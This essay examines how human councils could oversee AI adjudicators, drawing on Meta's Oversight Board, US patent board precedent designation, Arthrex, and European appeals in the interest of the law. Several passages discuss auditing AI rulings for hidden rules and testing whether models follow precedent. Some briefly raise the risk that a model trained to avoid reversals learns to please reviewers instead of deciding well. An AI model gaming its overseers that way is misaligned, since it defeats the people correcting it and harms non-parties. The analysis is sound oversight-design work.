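*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. Its headline refers to 90 per cent of review staff, but 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, says that human review might fall by more than 90 per cent for certain types of content. By June, Meta had switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, which it trained on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's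 *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026).

Meta says the new systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people when they act against violating content, and find 10 per cent more violations. Employees who spoke to the Guardian called the change "a mess" and said the AI misses nuance, especially outside English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays both accounts. They could both be right, because an average can improve while results get worse in languages that make up a small part of the test.

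It is less clear who hears the first appeal. According to the Chinese summary, human reviewers usually do, but a month later Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that wrongly banned users could often challenge the ban only through more AI. If appeals over posts start to work the same way, the Board's members and staff could be the first people to look at a case.

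### A breast cancer post and the software that removed it

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture about the symptoms of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs showed nipples. The company's nudity policy made an exception for breast cancer awareness, but its software removed the post. After the Board selected the case, the company restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board still overturned the removal in January 2021.

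The binding part of the ruling had no practical effect because the post was already back up. Only the recommendations might help other users. The Board asked for software that was better at reading text inside images. It also asked the company to tell users when software had removed their posts, have human reviewers hear appeals against those removals, and audit a representative sample of the removals.

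Meta then improved how Instagram recognises breast cancer messages in text on images. During 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. One case therefore helped many more people than the Board could ever hear individually.

But the engineers' fix left out much of the ruling. The Board had considered why someone would show a nipple and the harm of silencing health information, while the engineers could build only a better detector for words about one disease. The detector does little for an uncaptioned photograph of the same symptoms or a post about a different illness. It also leaves the judgement to a human reviewer, so it becomes less useful as Meta cuts the number of reviewers.

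A ruling that depends on particular words is easier to put into software, because a moderator or a program can follow an instruction to allow a phrase in political protest. After a Board decision on Iranian protest content, Instagram posts containing the phrase *marg bar Khamenei* (literally "death to Khamenei") rose by 29 per cent, according to the account of the Board's five-year report, though events in Iran may explain some of the increase.

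Exceptions that depend on a post's purpose still cause trouble. According to the Oversight Board's list of decisions, the Board took up four removals of graphic posts meant to raise awareness in 2026. It also took up five removals of slurs used in a positive way. On 1 September it published another decision, *Graphic Videos From Iran*, about two awareness-raising videos. These were summary decisions, and Meta's staff could evidently see the mistake once the Board had pointed it out, but it was difficult to get the system to detect the next one.

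### How rare review can discipline many judges

The US Supreme Court also hears very few of the cases people bring to it, yet lower courts mostly follow its rulings. *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) offers an explanation that treats review as an audit. A higher court checks a few decisions, choosing those it is likely to disagree with.

In the model, a conservative higher court and a more liberal lower court disagree about when a police search is so intrusive that a court should exclude the evidence. The lower court knows all the facts, but the higher court sees only the obvious ones, such as whether the police searched a home or had a warrant, unless it conducts a full review, which takes resources.

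When the two courts disagree about a case, the lower court can follow the higher court's rule and lose 1 unit of satisfaction, because it thinks the result is wrong. Or it can follow its own rule and lose nothing unless the higher court reviews the case. If the case is reviewed, the lower court loses the same 1 unit plus *e*, the embarrassment of a reversal. With a probability of review *r*, the lower court loses *r*(1 + *e*) on average by defying the higher court. It will therefore obey when *r* is greater than 1/(1 + *e*).

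If a reversal hurts a judge half as much as a wrong result, the higher court must threaten to review two-thirds of such decisions. If it hurts nine times as much, threatening to review 10 per cent is enough. Judges dislike reversal because frequent reversals lower their standing among their colleagues.

The higher court can also focus its reviews on decisions it is likely to disagree with. When a liberal court admits evidence, a more conservative superior needn't review the decision, because it can assume it would have done the same. Cameron and colleagues tested this on about 270 search cases that litigants appealed to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986. The Court took only about 7 per cent of appealed search cases in that period. According to the fitted model, it took about half of those in which a liberal court had excluded evidence, and almost none in which the lower court had admitted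 it, except after the most intrusive searches. A judge tempted to defy the Court therefore faced a serious risk of review despite the low overall rate.

Lax (2003), in *Certiorari and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, found that the Supreme Court can achieve only a limited amount by choosing its cases. Lindquist, Haire and Songer, in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals*, found that the Court also decides where to focus by looking at whole courts, including how often their judges dissent and how often they are reversed. The Oversight Board could do something similar by taking more cases from the languages and policies in which Meta's internal appeals succeed most often.

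If the Board reviewed one in every 8,000 appeals, spread evenly, the risk of reversal would deter a moderator from disobeying its rules only if the moderator disliked reversal about 8,000 times as much as a wrong result, and no moderator does. The Board is more likely to review prominent cases, but it chooses them for their importance, not for signs of disobedience. Any discipline it exerts is probably on Meta's managers, who have to respond to its decisions in public.

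The model also includes a cost of review, and the higher court reviews a case only if the chance of a bad decision exceeds the ratio of that cost to the harm of one bad decision. Cameron and colleagues infer that the Supreme Court will largely abandon technically demanding fields that interest it little, such as patent and admiralty law. This is a worrying sign for human review of very capable machines. As their reasoning gets harder to follow, each review takes more work, so a rational council would review the fewest decisions where people understand the machines least. The theory also covers only the enforcement of existing rules and leaves out the creation of new ones, which is the job the Board's charter emphasises.

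### A replacement for the fear of reversal

A content classifier can't be embarrassed in front of colleagues. In the model, as *e* falls to zero, the necessary probability of review rises to one, so a council would have to check every disputed case. Deterrence is therefore a poor way to control machines, but it may also be unnecessary. An operator can change the classifier, and with it every later decision, without the persuasion or pressure needed to move a judge who disagrees with a ruling.

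Training the model to apply the ruling accurately is difficult, because adding one corrected post to millions of training examples would have very little effect. Engineers would have to write many variations, such as the breast cancer photographs with other captions or none, and pornography with a medical caption, which should still come down. Each set of examples is an interpretation of the ruling, and at present Meta's staff would write it without the Board's approval.

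An operator can apply the Board's rulings more directly with a language model, by putting the Board's actual reasons into its instructions. GPT-5 applied legal rules very reliably in Posner and Saran's experiment, which suggests that a moderation model might handle "allow nudity that teaches people about disease" better than the older detector did. The Board could keep a private set of test posts for each ruling, and Meta could run every new version of the model on them before release. A failed test would show that the new version no longer followed the precedent, long before hundreds of users had to appeal.

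The company would still need a reason to want the model to pass. Fines, publicity or a power for the Board to block a release could provide one, but at present the Board has only publicity. Training the model to avoid reversals would bring back something like *e*, though the model might learn to please reviewers instead of deciding cases well.

Meta's model also learned from human moderators, and there are now fewer of them. If they stop making new decisions, later versions will depend more on old judgements or on the model's own output. Fifty Board rulings a year could correct some of the resulting drift, but they couldn't replace the moderators' decisions as training data.

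### Criticisms and the Board's replies

Critics usually complain that the Board helps almost nobody who appeals to it. The Board replies that it chooses cases whose lessons apply widely. In its five-year review, it says it has made Meta's platforms more transparent and accountable, but also admits to "frustrations". The breast cancer detector supports the Board's defence. But the defence depends on Meta's willingness to carry out the Board's recommendations, which Meta can refuse, unlike the Board's rulings. *Meta's Oversight Board*, a scholarly assessment from 2022, proposes addressing some of the Board's weaknesses by changing how it uses precedent.

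The Board also needs the right kinds of case to choose from. For years its docket did not include account bans, although they frustrated users greatly. It took its first ban case in the second half of 2025. By June 2026 it was raising "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

In October the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement on election integrity after Meta had wrongly acted against an Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement in the United States. The Board said that Meta's safeguards should have caught the error and asked why the account was not in cross-check, a programme that gives prominent accounts extra human review (Prokerala's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026)). The Board will eventually notice an error affecting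 an account that well known, but it probably won't notice when a small shop loses its account through the same fault.

Critics also point out that Meta pays for the Board. The money goes through a trust, and Meta can't take back what it has given. The trustees may not interfere in cases, and members can't lose their seats over their decisions. These rules protect the Board's rulings in the near term but do less to secure its long-term future, because Meta appoints the trustees and decides, after reading the trust's reports, whether to extend funding beyond 2027. Meta's control over data seems a more serious problem for reviewing machine precedent than its control over funding.

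The Board is also slow, and its timetable has become longer. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review* (2024) set a target of reaching a decision within 90 days of receiving an appeal. Under the 2025 bylaws, the Board has 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within 90 days of announcing the selection. A software fault that wrongly removes 1,000 posts a day would remove 180,000 during a six-month case, and Meta then has another 60 days to respond to the recommendations. The Board has a fast track that takes at most 30 days, but can use it only if Meta asks or agrees.

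## The US patent board: deciding which rulings become precedent

Even a 30-day review leaves a bad rule in force for a long time if arbiters apply it thousands of times a day. A council could avoid this by letting each ruling settle only its own dispute until people approved it as precedent. The US Patent Trial and Appeal Board works this way. Its judges issue thousands of decisions a year, and nearly all bind only the parties. A decision binds later panels only once the head of the patent office designates it precedential.

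The Board is part of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) and has more than 200 administrative patent judges, who usually sit in panels of three. They hear appeals from inventors whose applications an examiner has refused, and they can also reconsider patents the office has already granted. In the most common procedure for reconsidering a patent, inter partes review, anyone except the patent's owner can ask the Board to cancel it. The office first decides whether to open the review, a step called institution, and a panel then has 12 to 18 months to rule. The loser can appeal to a federal court, which decides questions of law afresh.

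### From routine to precedential

Every ordinary decision starts as "routine", meaning it settles its own case and has no authority over any other. The USPTO's *Standard Operating Procedure 2 (Revision 10)*, from 2018, describes two higher grades. Panels should follow an "informative" decision in most cases unless they can justify departing from it. They must follow a "precedential" decision whenever the facts or issues are similar. The Director, who runs the office, can give either status to one part of a decision and leave the rest routine.

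Anyone can nominate a decision, anonymously if they wish, through a form on USPTO's *Precedential and informative decisions* page. Since June 2024, they can also use the form to request that a decision lose its precedential or informative status (USPTO, 2024). Under the 2018 procedure, nominators had to give reasons and list any conflicting decisions they knew of. Five senior judges then voted on a recommendation to the Director. Before voting, they could invite comments from the whole Board, usually for five business days.

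The office replaced that version in July 2023. USPTO's *Addendum to Standard Operating Procedure 2 (Rev. 11)* (2025) provides for a five-member Advisory Committee, with one member each from the Board, the Director's office, patent examination, the general counsel's office and the policy staff. The Director still makes the final choice of which rulings become precedent.

Until 2018, a majority of the Board's roughly 270 judges had to approve each precedent. The law firm Finnegan (2018) counted only about ten trial decisions that became precedential in six years. The pace rose after the judges lost their vote. USPTO's list of precedents shows at least 14 designations in 2019, none in 2024, four in 2025 and six in the first three months of 2026. WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2026) adds a seventh for 2026, dated 22 June. The office removes withdrawn precedents from the list, so the true totals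 may be higher. In spring 2026 the list held 106 decisions dating back to 1994, few enough that a new judge could read them all in a few weeks.

Directors now use designation mainly to make their own rulings precedential. Of the 11 decisions designated between May 2025 and June 2026, nine came from the Director or an acting Director, and only one, dating from 2015, came from an ordinary panel. This is closer to writing rules than to reviewing rules written by others. A council supervising AI adjudicators might also drift toward writing its own rules, though its members would at least understand them.

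### Taking a precedent back

The Director can withdraw precedents as well as create them. A petitioner must name the "real parties in interest", meaning whoever is behind the challenge. Under a 2020 precedent, *SharkNinja v. iRobot*, panels could usually open a review without deciding who those parties were. According to USPTO (2026), the office removed the decision's precedential status on 26 September 2025. On 28 October it made *Corning Optical* precedential, a ten-year-old decision that had dismissed a petition for failing to name all the real parties in interest.

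IPWatchdog's *USPTO De-Designates Two PTAB Decisions on RPIs in Light of Corning Optical* (2026) reports that the Director, John Squires, said he made the change because foreign state-backed actors were exploiting the Board's proceedings. The reversal took 32 days and needed no new case. A council that discovered a harmful precedent set by an AI adjudicator would want the same power, but people who relied on the old rule would get little warning, and a new Director can reverse the policy again.

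Mistakes can also take effect quickly. In December 2025 the office posted 14 designations in error and soon removed them. Robertson (2026) reported in *USPTO again designates discretionary denial PTAB decisions as precedential, informative* that the office designated 13 of the same decisions on purpose in January. Patent lawyers could wait for the office to correct the list, but machine arbiters that read it automatically might have applied the 14 decisions in every relevant case until someone noticed. A council would therefore need a short delay between publishing a precedent and putting it into force.

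### United States v. Arthrex

The Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021) made clear that controlling precedent is different from controlling decisions. Smith & Nephew, a competitor of Arthrex, challenged Arthrex's patent on a surgical device that reattaches soft tissue to bone, and three of the Board's judges found the patent invalid. Arthrex then argued that the judges had no constitutional authority to make that decision.

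Under the US Constitution, the President nominates "principal" officers and the Senate confirms them. A department head can appoint "inferior" officers, but a principal officer must supervise their work. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the patent judges, and no principal officer could reverse their decisions. Only the Board could rehear a case. If the judges found a patent invalid, the Director had to cancel it, even if he disagreed. Five of the nine justices held that this was too much power for inferior officers.

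The Director could already choose which decisions became precedents, and the Court counted this among his powers. But a precedent affects only later cases. If the Director had thought the judges were wrong about the surgical device, he could have kept their reasoning from binding other panels, but Arthrex would still have lost its patent. A council that could only choose which AI rulings become precedent would likewise be unable to change the outcome of a case it thought was wrongly decided.

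In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the Director had plenty of control because he picked the judges for each case, issued binding policy and could convene a special panel that included himself to rehear a decision. The government argued similarly, adding that the Director could pack a panel with judges likely to agree with him. "That is not the solution. It is the problem," the Supreme Court replied. It reasoned that if a Director gets the result he wants by choosing the judges, the parties don't get an impartial panel and the public can't tell whom to blame.

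As a remedy, the Court let the Director review the Board's final decisions and replace them with his own, but it did not require him to read them all. In the passage quoted in Jones Day's *Supreme Court Arthrex Decided* (2021), the Court said that what matters is his discretion to review. That discretion makes him responsible for the decisions he leaves alone as well as those he changes, and the President is responsible for him.

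A duty to review every decision might well have been worse. According to the opinion, the first Patent Board, in 1790, consisted of three senior government officials, including Thomas Jefferson. He admitted that for lack of time he had given "undue & uninformed opinions" on valuable rights, and Congress abandoned the arrangement in 1793.

### Is an unused power of review real supervision?

At first the Director rarely used the new power. Managing IP's *What does USPTO director review really change?* covers 100 cases that had been on hold because of *Arthrex*, and parties had asked for review in at least 37 of them by the end of November 2021. The office had decided ten of these requests and granted one. Mondaq's *Update on Director Review Grants of PTAB Decisions 2.5 Years After Arthrex* counts 33 reviews in the first two and a half years, or about 13 a year. Parties filed 1,433 petitions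 in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Rothwell Figg's *Trial Statistics Trends at the PTAB*. At 13 reviews a year, the Director would review fewer than one case for every 100 petitions.

Only 12 of the 33 reviews followed a party's request. The Director began the other 21 on her own initiative, which suggests that someone in the office was reading decisions and looking for problems. Without such readers, the Director could correct only the mistakes that a losing party chose to raise.

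Directors later used reviews more forcefully. *Squires Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty at PTAB* (2026) describes how Kathi Vidal, the Director under President Biden, used them heavily to align the Board with her plans. Squires has used them to close cases that were already open. USPTO's *Status of Director Review requests* records three decisions on 12 May 2026 alone in which he cancelled the opening of a case. The power that *Arthrex* created existed throughout, but how much supervision it produced depended on who held it and what that person wanted.

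Since October 2025, Squires has also decided himself whether to institute each review, mostly in short notices without reasons, according to Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Designates as Precedential or Informative Fifteen AIA Decisions*. USPTO's *Trial Stats June 2026* (2026) records 681 decisions on discretionary grounds and 416 on the merits or other grounds in the nine months to June. If one person had made all of these, he would have made about six every working day, many of them on highly technical patents. This arrangement meets the Court's demand for an accountable official, but nobody could give each petition much thought at that rate.

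*Arthrex* concerns the appointment of government officers, so it wouldn't govern a private AI arbiter, but its reasoning is still useful for designing a council. Accountability requires that the council be able to reverse any ruling, even if it rarely does. The council also needs people who look for bad rulings if the rulings are to be accurate, and the Court did not ask whether the Director had such people.

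### Unpublished opinions

US federal appeals courts sort their decisions too. They label more than 80 per cent of their opinions "unpublished", which now means available online but not binding on later panels. Judges defend the practice as a way to save time. In *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), Judge Alex Kozinski explained that an opinion meant only for the parties can be short, because they know the facts, while a precedent needs careful wording to work in cases the judges haven't seen. He argued that if judges had to write every opinion as a precedent, they would have less time for each and would write worse precedents.

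Critics reply that a court shouldn't be free to disregard its own earlier decisions. In *Anastasoff v. United States* (2000), a taxpayer whose refund claim had reached the tax authority a day late argued that the date she mailed it should count. The same court had rejected this argument in an unpublished opinion eight years earlier. She said that opinion didn't bind the new panel. The panel held that it did, and that a rule allowing judges to disregard it was unconstitutional. The full court later vacated the decision because the government had paid her, so the constitutional question remained open.

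Courts can also use the label to avoid binding themselves in later cases. When the Supreme Court declined to hear *Plumley v. Austin* in 2015, Justice Thomas objected that the lower court had left a long and divided opinion unpublished. He saw no reason for this except to avoid making binding law.

Another complaint is that unpublished opinions create law for insiders. A government department or insurer that appears in court every week learns how the judges decide in practice, while someone with a single case reads only the official precedents. Since 2007 all federal appeals courts have had to let lawyers cite new unpublished opinions, which helps those with time to search for them. The patent board has posted most of its final decisions online since 1997, so outsiders can study them. Notices without reasons bring the problem back, because only a firm that follows hundreds of petitions can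 work out what persuades the Director. In January 2026 the office designated 15 decisions on this subject, which give everyone else some guidance.

### How much reading designation would save

A council could apply the same system to machine arbiters. The operator would keep undesignated rulings out of the database that arbiters search, so no arbiter could cite them, and the council would read only rulings proposed as precedents. If arbiters issue a million rulings a day, reading each for an hour would take about 228,000 full-time reviewers. If people or software propose 100 of those rulings a day and the council spends eight hours on each, it would need about 180 reviewers.

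This saves enough work to make careful review practical. Reviewers could hear argument, consult engineers and consider how the rule would apply in cases unlike the original.

Who nominates rulings matters a great deal, because a delivery company that wins under the fly-beneath rule has every reason to nominate that ruling but not the ones it lost. The old requirement to list conflicting decisions would help, and software could list them more thoroughly than a lawyer with an interest in the outcome.

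Until the council decides, arbiters must treat the question as open. If the arbiters are different models, two streets may get opposite rulings about the same airspace on the same afternoon. Critics object to unpublished opinions for the same reason. A council could reduce this unfairness by deciding common questions first.

### Rules that are never proposed

If a single model hears every dispute, however, a rule can act as precedent without being designated. The model might apply the fly-beneath rule in 5,000 cases while the official list of precedents includes no ruling on low airspace, and keeping undesignated rulings out of the database would not stop the model from applying it.

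Designation works at the patent board because its more than 200 judges can disagree. When the Director leaves a decision as routine, the next panel can reason differently. When he withdraws a precedent, the judges read the notice and stop following it. A single model would keep ruling as before, so a council that refused to make the fly-beneath ruling a precedent might wrongly believe it had stopped the model from applying the rule.

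The council would therefore need to look for rules in the results. Software could group similar rulings and list every group in which nearly all the results are the same and no precedent covers the question. Some of these groups will be harmless, because a statute or the contract clearly requires the result.

To tell the difference, the council could give 20 varied disputes from a group to several human judges who haven't seen the model's answers. Suppose the judges split 60 to 40 in favour of flying beneath, and the model chooses it all 20 times. If the model were choosing independently each time with the same 60 per cent leaning, this would happen only about four times in 100,000, so it is evidently following a rule that existing law doesn't require. The disputes need to differ because 20 identical answers to the same file would show only that the model answers that file consistently.

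The next step is to put the rule into words. Testers could change one fact at a time, such as who filed first, how high the drones fly or whether anyone lives below, note when the result changes, and write down the rule they infer. They would then use it to predict the model's rulings in 200 new disputes. If they got 190 right, the council could debate the written rule as if someone had nominated it. If they got only 120 right, the council shouldn't approve the rule, because the model's actual rule might be too complicated for the testers to state.

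A last test would check whether the model follows the precedents the council designates. In a trial run, the council would designate the opposite rule, for instance that no second drone may fly beneath the first where people live, and give the model the same disputes again. If the model's rulings change to match, the council can govern it through precedents. GPT-4.1, which ignored Wyoming's rule in every run of the car-accident experiment, would probably have failed a test like this. The operator would have to retrain or replace any model that failed.

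If the model passes, the council still has to choose a rule. The Director can leave a question open when he disagrees with a panel, but if the council did the same, the fly-beneath rule would stay in place on every street.

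## Appeals on behalf of people who were not parties

The council can choose a rule for low airspace only if someone asks it to, and the people with the best reason to ask may have no right to. A judgment normally binds only the parties to the case, but the precedent it sets governs everyone whose dispute raises the same question, including people no court has heard. In an ordinary system, C is therefore subject to the fly-beneath rule but has no ruling to appeal.

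### Precedent and the right to a hearing

In *Stare Decisis and Due Process* (2003), Amy Coney Barrett, then a law professor and now a US Supreme Court justice, compared two doctrines that can affect a litigant in much the same way. Under issue preclusion, a court refuses to reopen a question that an earlier judgment settled, but only for people who were parties to the earlier case. Outsiders had no notice or hearing in that case, and the Constitution requires both before a court takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Under stare decisis, the practice of following precedent, the earlier ruling settles the question for outsiders too.

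Barrett's example resembles *Anastasoff*. Once a court has decided in one taxpayer's case that a refund claim counts only from the day it arrives, a second taxpayer may argue that her case is different, but she can't usefully argue that the rule is wrong. The first taxpayer had the only real chance to challenge the rule, and may have done it badly.

The usual reply is that the second taxpayer still gets a hearing, because she can ask the court to overrule the first case. Barrett accepts this in theory but thinks it misdescribes the federal appeals courts, where one panel of judges cannot overrule another. Only the full court or the Supreme Court can reject the earlier ruling, and even they want a "special justification" beyond its being wrong. One appeals court wrote that it "would not welcome" more appeals on a point it had settled. In another case, the judges said that schools should not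 make random drug testing a condition of joining extracurricular activities, but they followed a recent precedent that allowed it.

Barrett concludes that precedent applied this rigidly can violate the right to a hearing, and that courts should be more willing to overrule their mistakes. Courts should still consider people who have relied on the old rule, especially where the law allows more than one reasonable reading. She leaves aside lower courts' duty to obey higher ones, so her argument would apply most directly to arbiters that follow one another's decisions.

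Those arbiters could make the problem worse if they follow precedent as closely as the best models did in Posner and Saran's experiments. Human judges who dislike a precedent at least complain about it in print, which can prompt the full court to act. An operator could imitate this by having the arbiter apply the rule, record any new argument against it and send that argument to the council.

C could also try to distinguish the ruling, because the arbiter decided which of two operators should fly higher and never considered whether the people below must put up with either. The argument is good, but Barrett points out that early cases tend to define the terms of later ones even when they don't control the result. By the time C complains, operators will have planned their routes around the lower lane, and C will seem to be the one asking for a change.

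Some outsiders influence a precedent before it is set by filing amicus briefs, which are written arguments from non-parties, or by persuading the court to let them join the case. In 1997, outsiders who feared a Supreme Court ruling against affirmative action arranged a settlement in *Piscataway v. Taxman* just before the hearing. But these methods suit organisations that can watch the courts and pay lawyers. C would probably learn of the dispute when the drones arrived, and an arbiter that rules within minutes leaves no time to file a brief.

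### A public lawyer appeals and the parties keep their result

In France and the Netherlands, a public lawyer can ask the highest court to correct a bad rule that the parties have not challenged. This is called an appeal in the interest of the law, and it leaves the judgment in force between the original parties.

In France, the Procureur général at the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, brings these appeals. Rudloff (1991) explained in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Lois constitutionnelles*, a report to the French Senate, that the Procureur général can appeal a civil decision only if it is contrary to the law and the parties have either let the deadline for appeal pass or carried out the decision. The Procureur général has five years to act, according to French Business Law's *Article 639-1*, and the parties have two months to send written comments.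 If the Cour de cassation annuls the decision, the parties can't use the annulment to avoid what the decision required of them.

In one French case, a wife was sterile, so another woman conceived a child with the husband's sperm and gave it up at birth. The wife applied to adopt the child. In June 1990 the Paris Court of Appeal allowed the adoption and declared surrogacy lawful in light of current technology and morality. The couple had no reason to appeal, but the Procureur général appealed. In *Procureur-général v. Cassation* (1991), the Cour de cassation held that such agreements are unlawful because people may not dispose of the human body or trade in civil status. It annulled the Paris decision "purely in the interest of the law", but the adoption stood.

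The family in the 1991 case was spared the new rule, but families who had taken no part in that case were subject to it. Parliament later wrote the ban into the Civil Code. In a 2003 case before the Cour de cassation, people appealed after lower courts refused to let them adopt a surrogate's child. They argued that nobody could have foreseen the ban before the 1991 ruling, and lost because the court thought the ban followed from general principles already in the Code. In 2017, 26 years after the original ruling, the court relaxed the rule, holding that surrogacy abroad doesn't by itself prevent the father's spouse from adopting the child.

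An appeal meant to protect outsiders can thus bind other outsiders whom the court has not heard. In the Netherlands, the committee report *Versterking van de cassatierechtspraak* recommended wider use of the procedure. It also recommended letting interested people comment, since otherwise nobody argues the other side.

The Dutch Procurator General appealed in the interest of the law in a case about Royal IHC, a shipbuilder in financial trouble. Dutch law lets a court approve a debt plan over the objections of some creditors, and nobody can appeal against the approval. In March 2023 a Rotterdam court approved a plan that made IHC's lenders keep lending on changed terms. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's annual report for 2024, *Het parket bij de Hoge Raad*, the Procurator General invited comments before appealing and published the replies. One reply came from the banks' trade association,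 the Nederlandse Vereniging van Banken (2024), which was not a party.

In October 2024 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a restructuring plan may reduce creditors' rights but may not impose heavier obligations on them. The law firm Freshfields' *Dutch Supreme Court provides clarity on aspects of the WHOA* (2024) notes that the judgment guides future plans but doesn't affect the parties to the case. IHC's lenders gained nothing from it, and by then the Rotterdam ruling had stood for 19 months.

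A smaller Dutch case is closer to the airspace dispute. One appeal court ran a pilot in which experienced court lawyers examined witnesses in place of a judge. Both the prosecution and the defence had consented, so neither was likely to complain. The Procurator General took the question to the Supreme Court, which held in 2025 that the practice was not allowed, according to the court's *Cassation in the interest of the law*. A council could use the same procedure when A and B are both content with a rule that harms C.

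### How often the public lawyer acts

The French procedure was rare when Rudloff described it, with only two appeals in three years. The Dutch use theirs more, and the annual reports give these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 38 | 37 |
| Refusals sent | 18 | 30 |
| Appeals filed | 12 | 8 |

The Dutch Procurator General is independent and not part of the prosecution service, according to the Dutch Supreme Court's *The Procurator General's Office at the Supreme Court*. This independence makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the office is choosing its cases well. Van Oven (1999) complained in a Dutch parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Van Oven c.s*, that nobody reported systematically on when the Procurator General acted and when he declined. The annual reports now give the totals and the most common reason for refusal.

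A request can fail because the question doesn't need clarifying. In 2024, for example, some failed because they hadn't shown enough disagreement between courts. This test is sensible for human judges, but a public advocate who applied it to a single model's rulings would reject C's complaint.

### England, third-party challenges and the American rule

England has a narrower version for criminal cases. When a jury acquits someone, the Attorney General can refer a point of law to the Court of Appeal, and the acquittal stands whatever the court decides. In January 2022 a jury acquitted four people over the toppling of a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston in Bristol. The court later held that human rights law did not protect such violent damage to property, but the acquittals stood. The Attorney General is a government minister, and giving a minister this power would be awkward if the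 government ran the arbiters.

The French third-party challenge, or *tierce opposition*, is an extraordinary remedy in Légifrance's *Code de procédure civile* (2021). It lets a person who was neither a party nor represented ask a court to reconsider the parts of a judgment that harm them. If the challenge succeeds, the judgment usually stays in force between the original parties but no longer harms the challenger. C could probably bring this challenge, because the ruling itself sent drones over C's house. Someone in another town whose arbiter copied the ruling would have to challenge that arbiter's ruling separately.

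American law is stricter. In *Marino v. Ortiz* (1988), white police officers in New York objected to the settlement of a discrimination suit over promotions. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't appeal because they had never become parties, though they could have asked to join the case. It made an exception in *Devlin v. Scardelletti* (2002) for a retired worker who had objected to a settlement that reduced his pension. He belonged to the class on whose behalf others had sued, and the settlement would bind him. The exception doesn't extend to outsiders affected only by the precedent a case sets. If Barrett is right that precedent can bind them just as firmly, it is hard to see why they should have so much less protection.

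### Why losing parties find errors cheaply

Shavell's 1995 model shows when losing parties will reveal an error by appealing. Let *G* be what the loser would gain from a reversal and *k* the cost of appealing. The chance of reversal is *q*₁ if the first decision was wrong and a smaller *q*₀ if it was right. A loser appeals when the expected gain exceeds the cost, so only people with a wrong decision will appeal when

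*q*₀*G* < *k* < *q*₁*G*.

Suppose $10,000 is at stake, and an appeal succeeds 60 per cent of the time against a wrong decision and 10 per cent of the time against a right one. The appeal is worth $6,000 to a loser who knows the decision was wrong and $1,000 to one who knows it was right. If it costs $3,000, only the first will appeal. The state can add a fee if an appeal costs less than $1,000, or a subsidy if it costs more than $6,000. The higher court then spends its time on cases where mistakes are likely, which may be cheaper than making every trial more careful.

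The model depends on losing parties knowing whether they were wronged. *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* says that the model partly assumes, rather than shows, that people bring only legitimate appeals. The errors in veterans' cases that nobody appealed are another reason to doubt that losing parties know when they were wronged.

C knows about the noise but may never have heard of the ruling. Suppose C does find out, and the noise costs C $200. With a 60 per cent chance of success, an appeal is worth $120 to C but costs $3,000. If 10,000 people live under similar lanes, they lose $2 million together, and the same appeal would be worth $1.2 million to the group. But none of them has a reason to pay for it alone, and each would prefer that a neighbour paid.

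The possibility of appeal also affects decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of appeal leads adjudicators to decide better, and that nobody bears the expense of an appeal when they decide well enough to avoid one. But only people who can appeal pose this threat. An arbiter trained to avoid reversals would learn to satisfy the parties, A and B, and might well do so in ways that harm C, who was not a party.

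### What C would need

C first needs notice of the ruling. Publishing every ruling isn't enough, because nobody will read a million a day. The arbiter could attach a list of the places and kinds of people a ruling is likely to affect, and C's agent could check the list against C's address. The arbiter will leave out effects it hasn't thought of, so the agent should also be able to trace a harm back to a ruling. If drones begin passing C's bedroom window, the agent could search for the ruling that allowed them.

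C also needs standing, meaning the right to bring the case. The French test would give C standing, because C has an interest that nobody represented. Meta's Oversight Board already accepts complaints from people who reported a post, but those people at least know that the post exists.

If the council copied the appeal in the interest of the law exactly, A and B would keep their result. C's successful argument would bring quieter nights to people on other streets, but the drones would still fly past C's window. Protecting the parties makes sense for an adoption, which a family has built its life around, but a flight path causes new harm every day. The council could apply the ruling to A and B too, giving them a month to change their routes and not penalizing them for past flights. French law has a precedent for this broad effect in a different kind of appeal, against judges who exceed their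 powers. Annulments in those appeals apply to everyone, according to French Business Law's *Article 639-3*.

A public advocate, a lawyer with a staff, could take over the cost of these appeals. The advocate would have the power to bring any ruling to the council, whether or not anyone had complained. This would help people who have no agent, or whose agent runs on the same model as the arbiter and does not flag the ruling. The office would be too small to review every ruling, so it would need auditors' samples and lists of fast-growing precedents.

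An advocate could also continue a case after the complainant drops out. Barrett notes that companies that are often in court settle cases they might lose, because they fear the precedent. A delivery company could offer C $500 to withdraw, and C's agent, which works only for C, should probably accept. The company could keep the rule by paying the strongest challenger to withdraw each time. In France and the Netherlands, the parties can't control the public lawyer by settling.

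### When every agent can appeal

If each person's agent can find harmful rulings and write an appeal for almost nothing, C no longer needs to spend $3,000. Shavell's model supports the objection that the human council would then receive more appeals than it could handle. An appeal against a correct decision over $200 still has an expected value of $20. If filing costs 50 cents, an agent that serves only its principal will appeal every ruling its principal dislikes, and the council can no longer learn anything from the fact that someone appealed.

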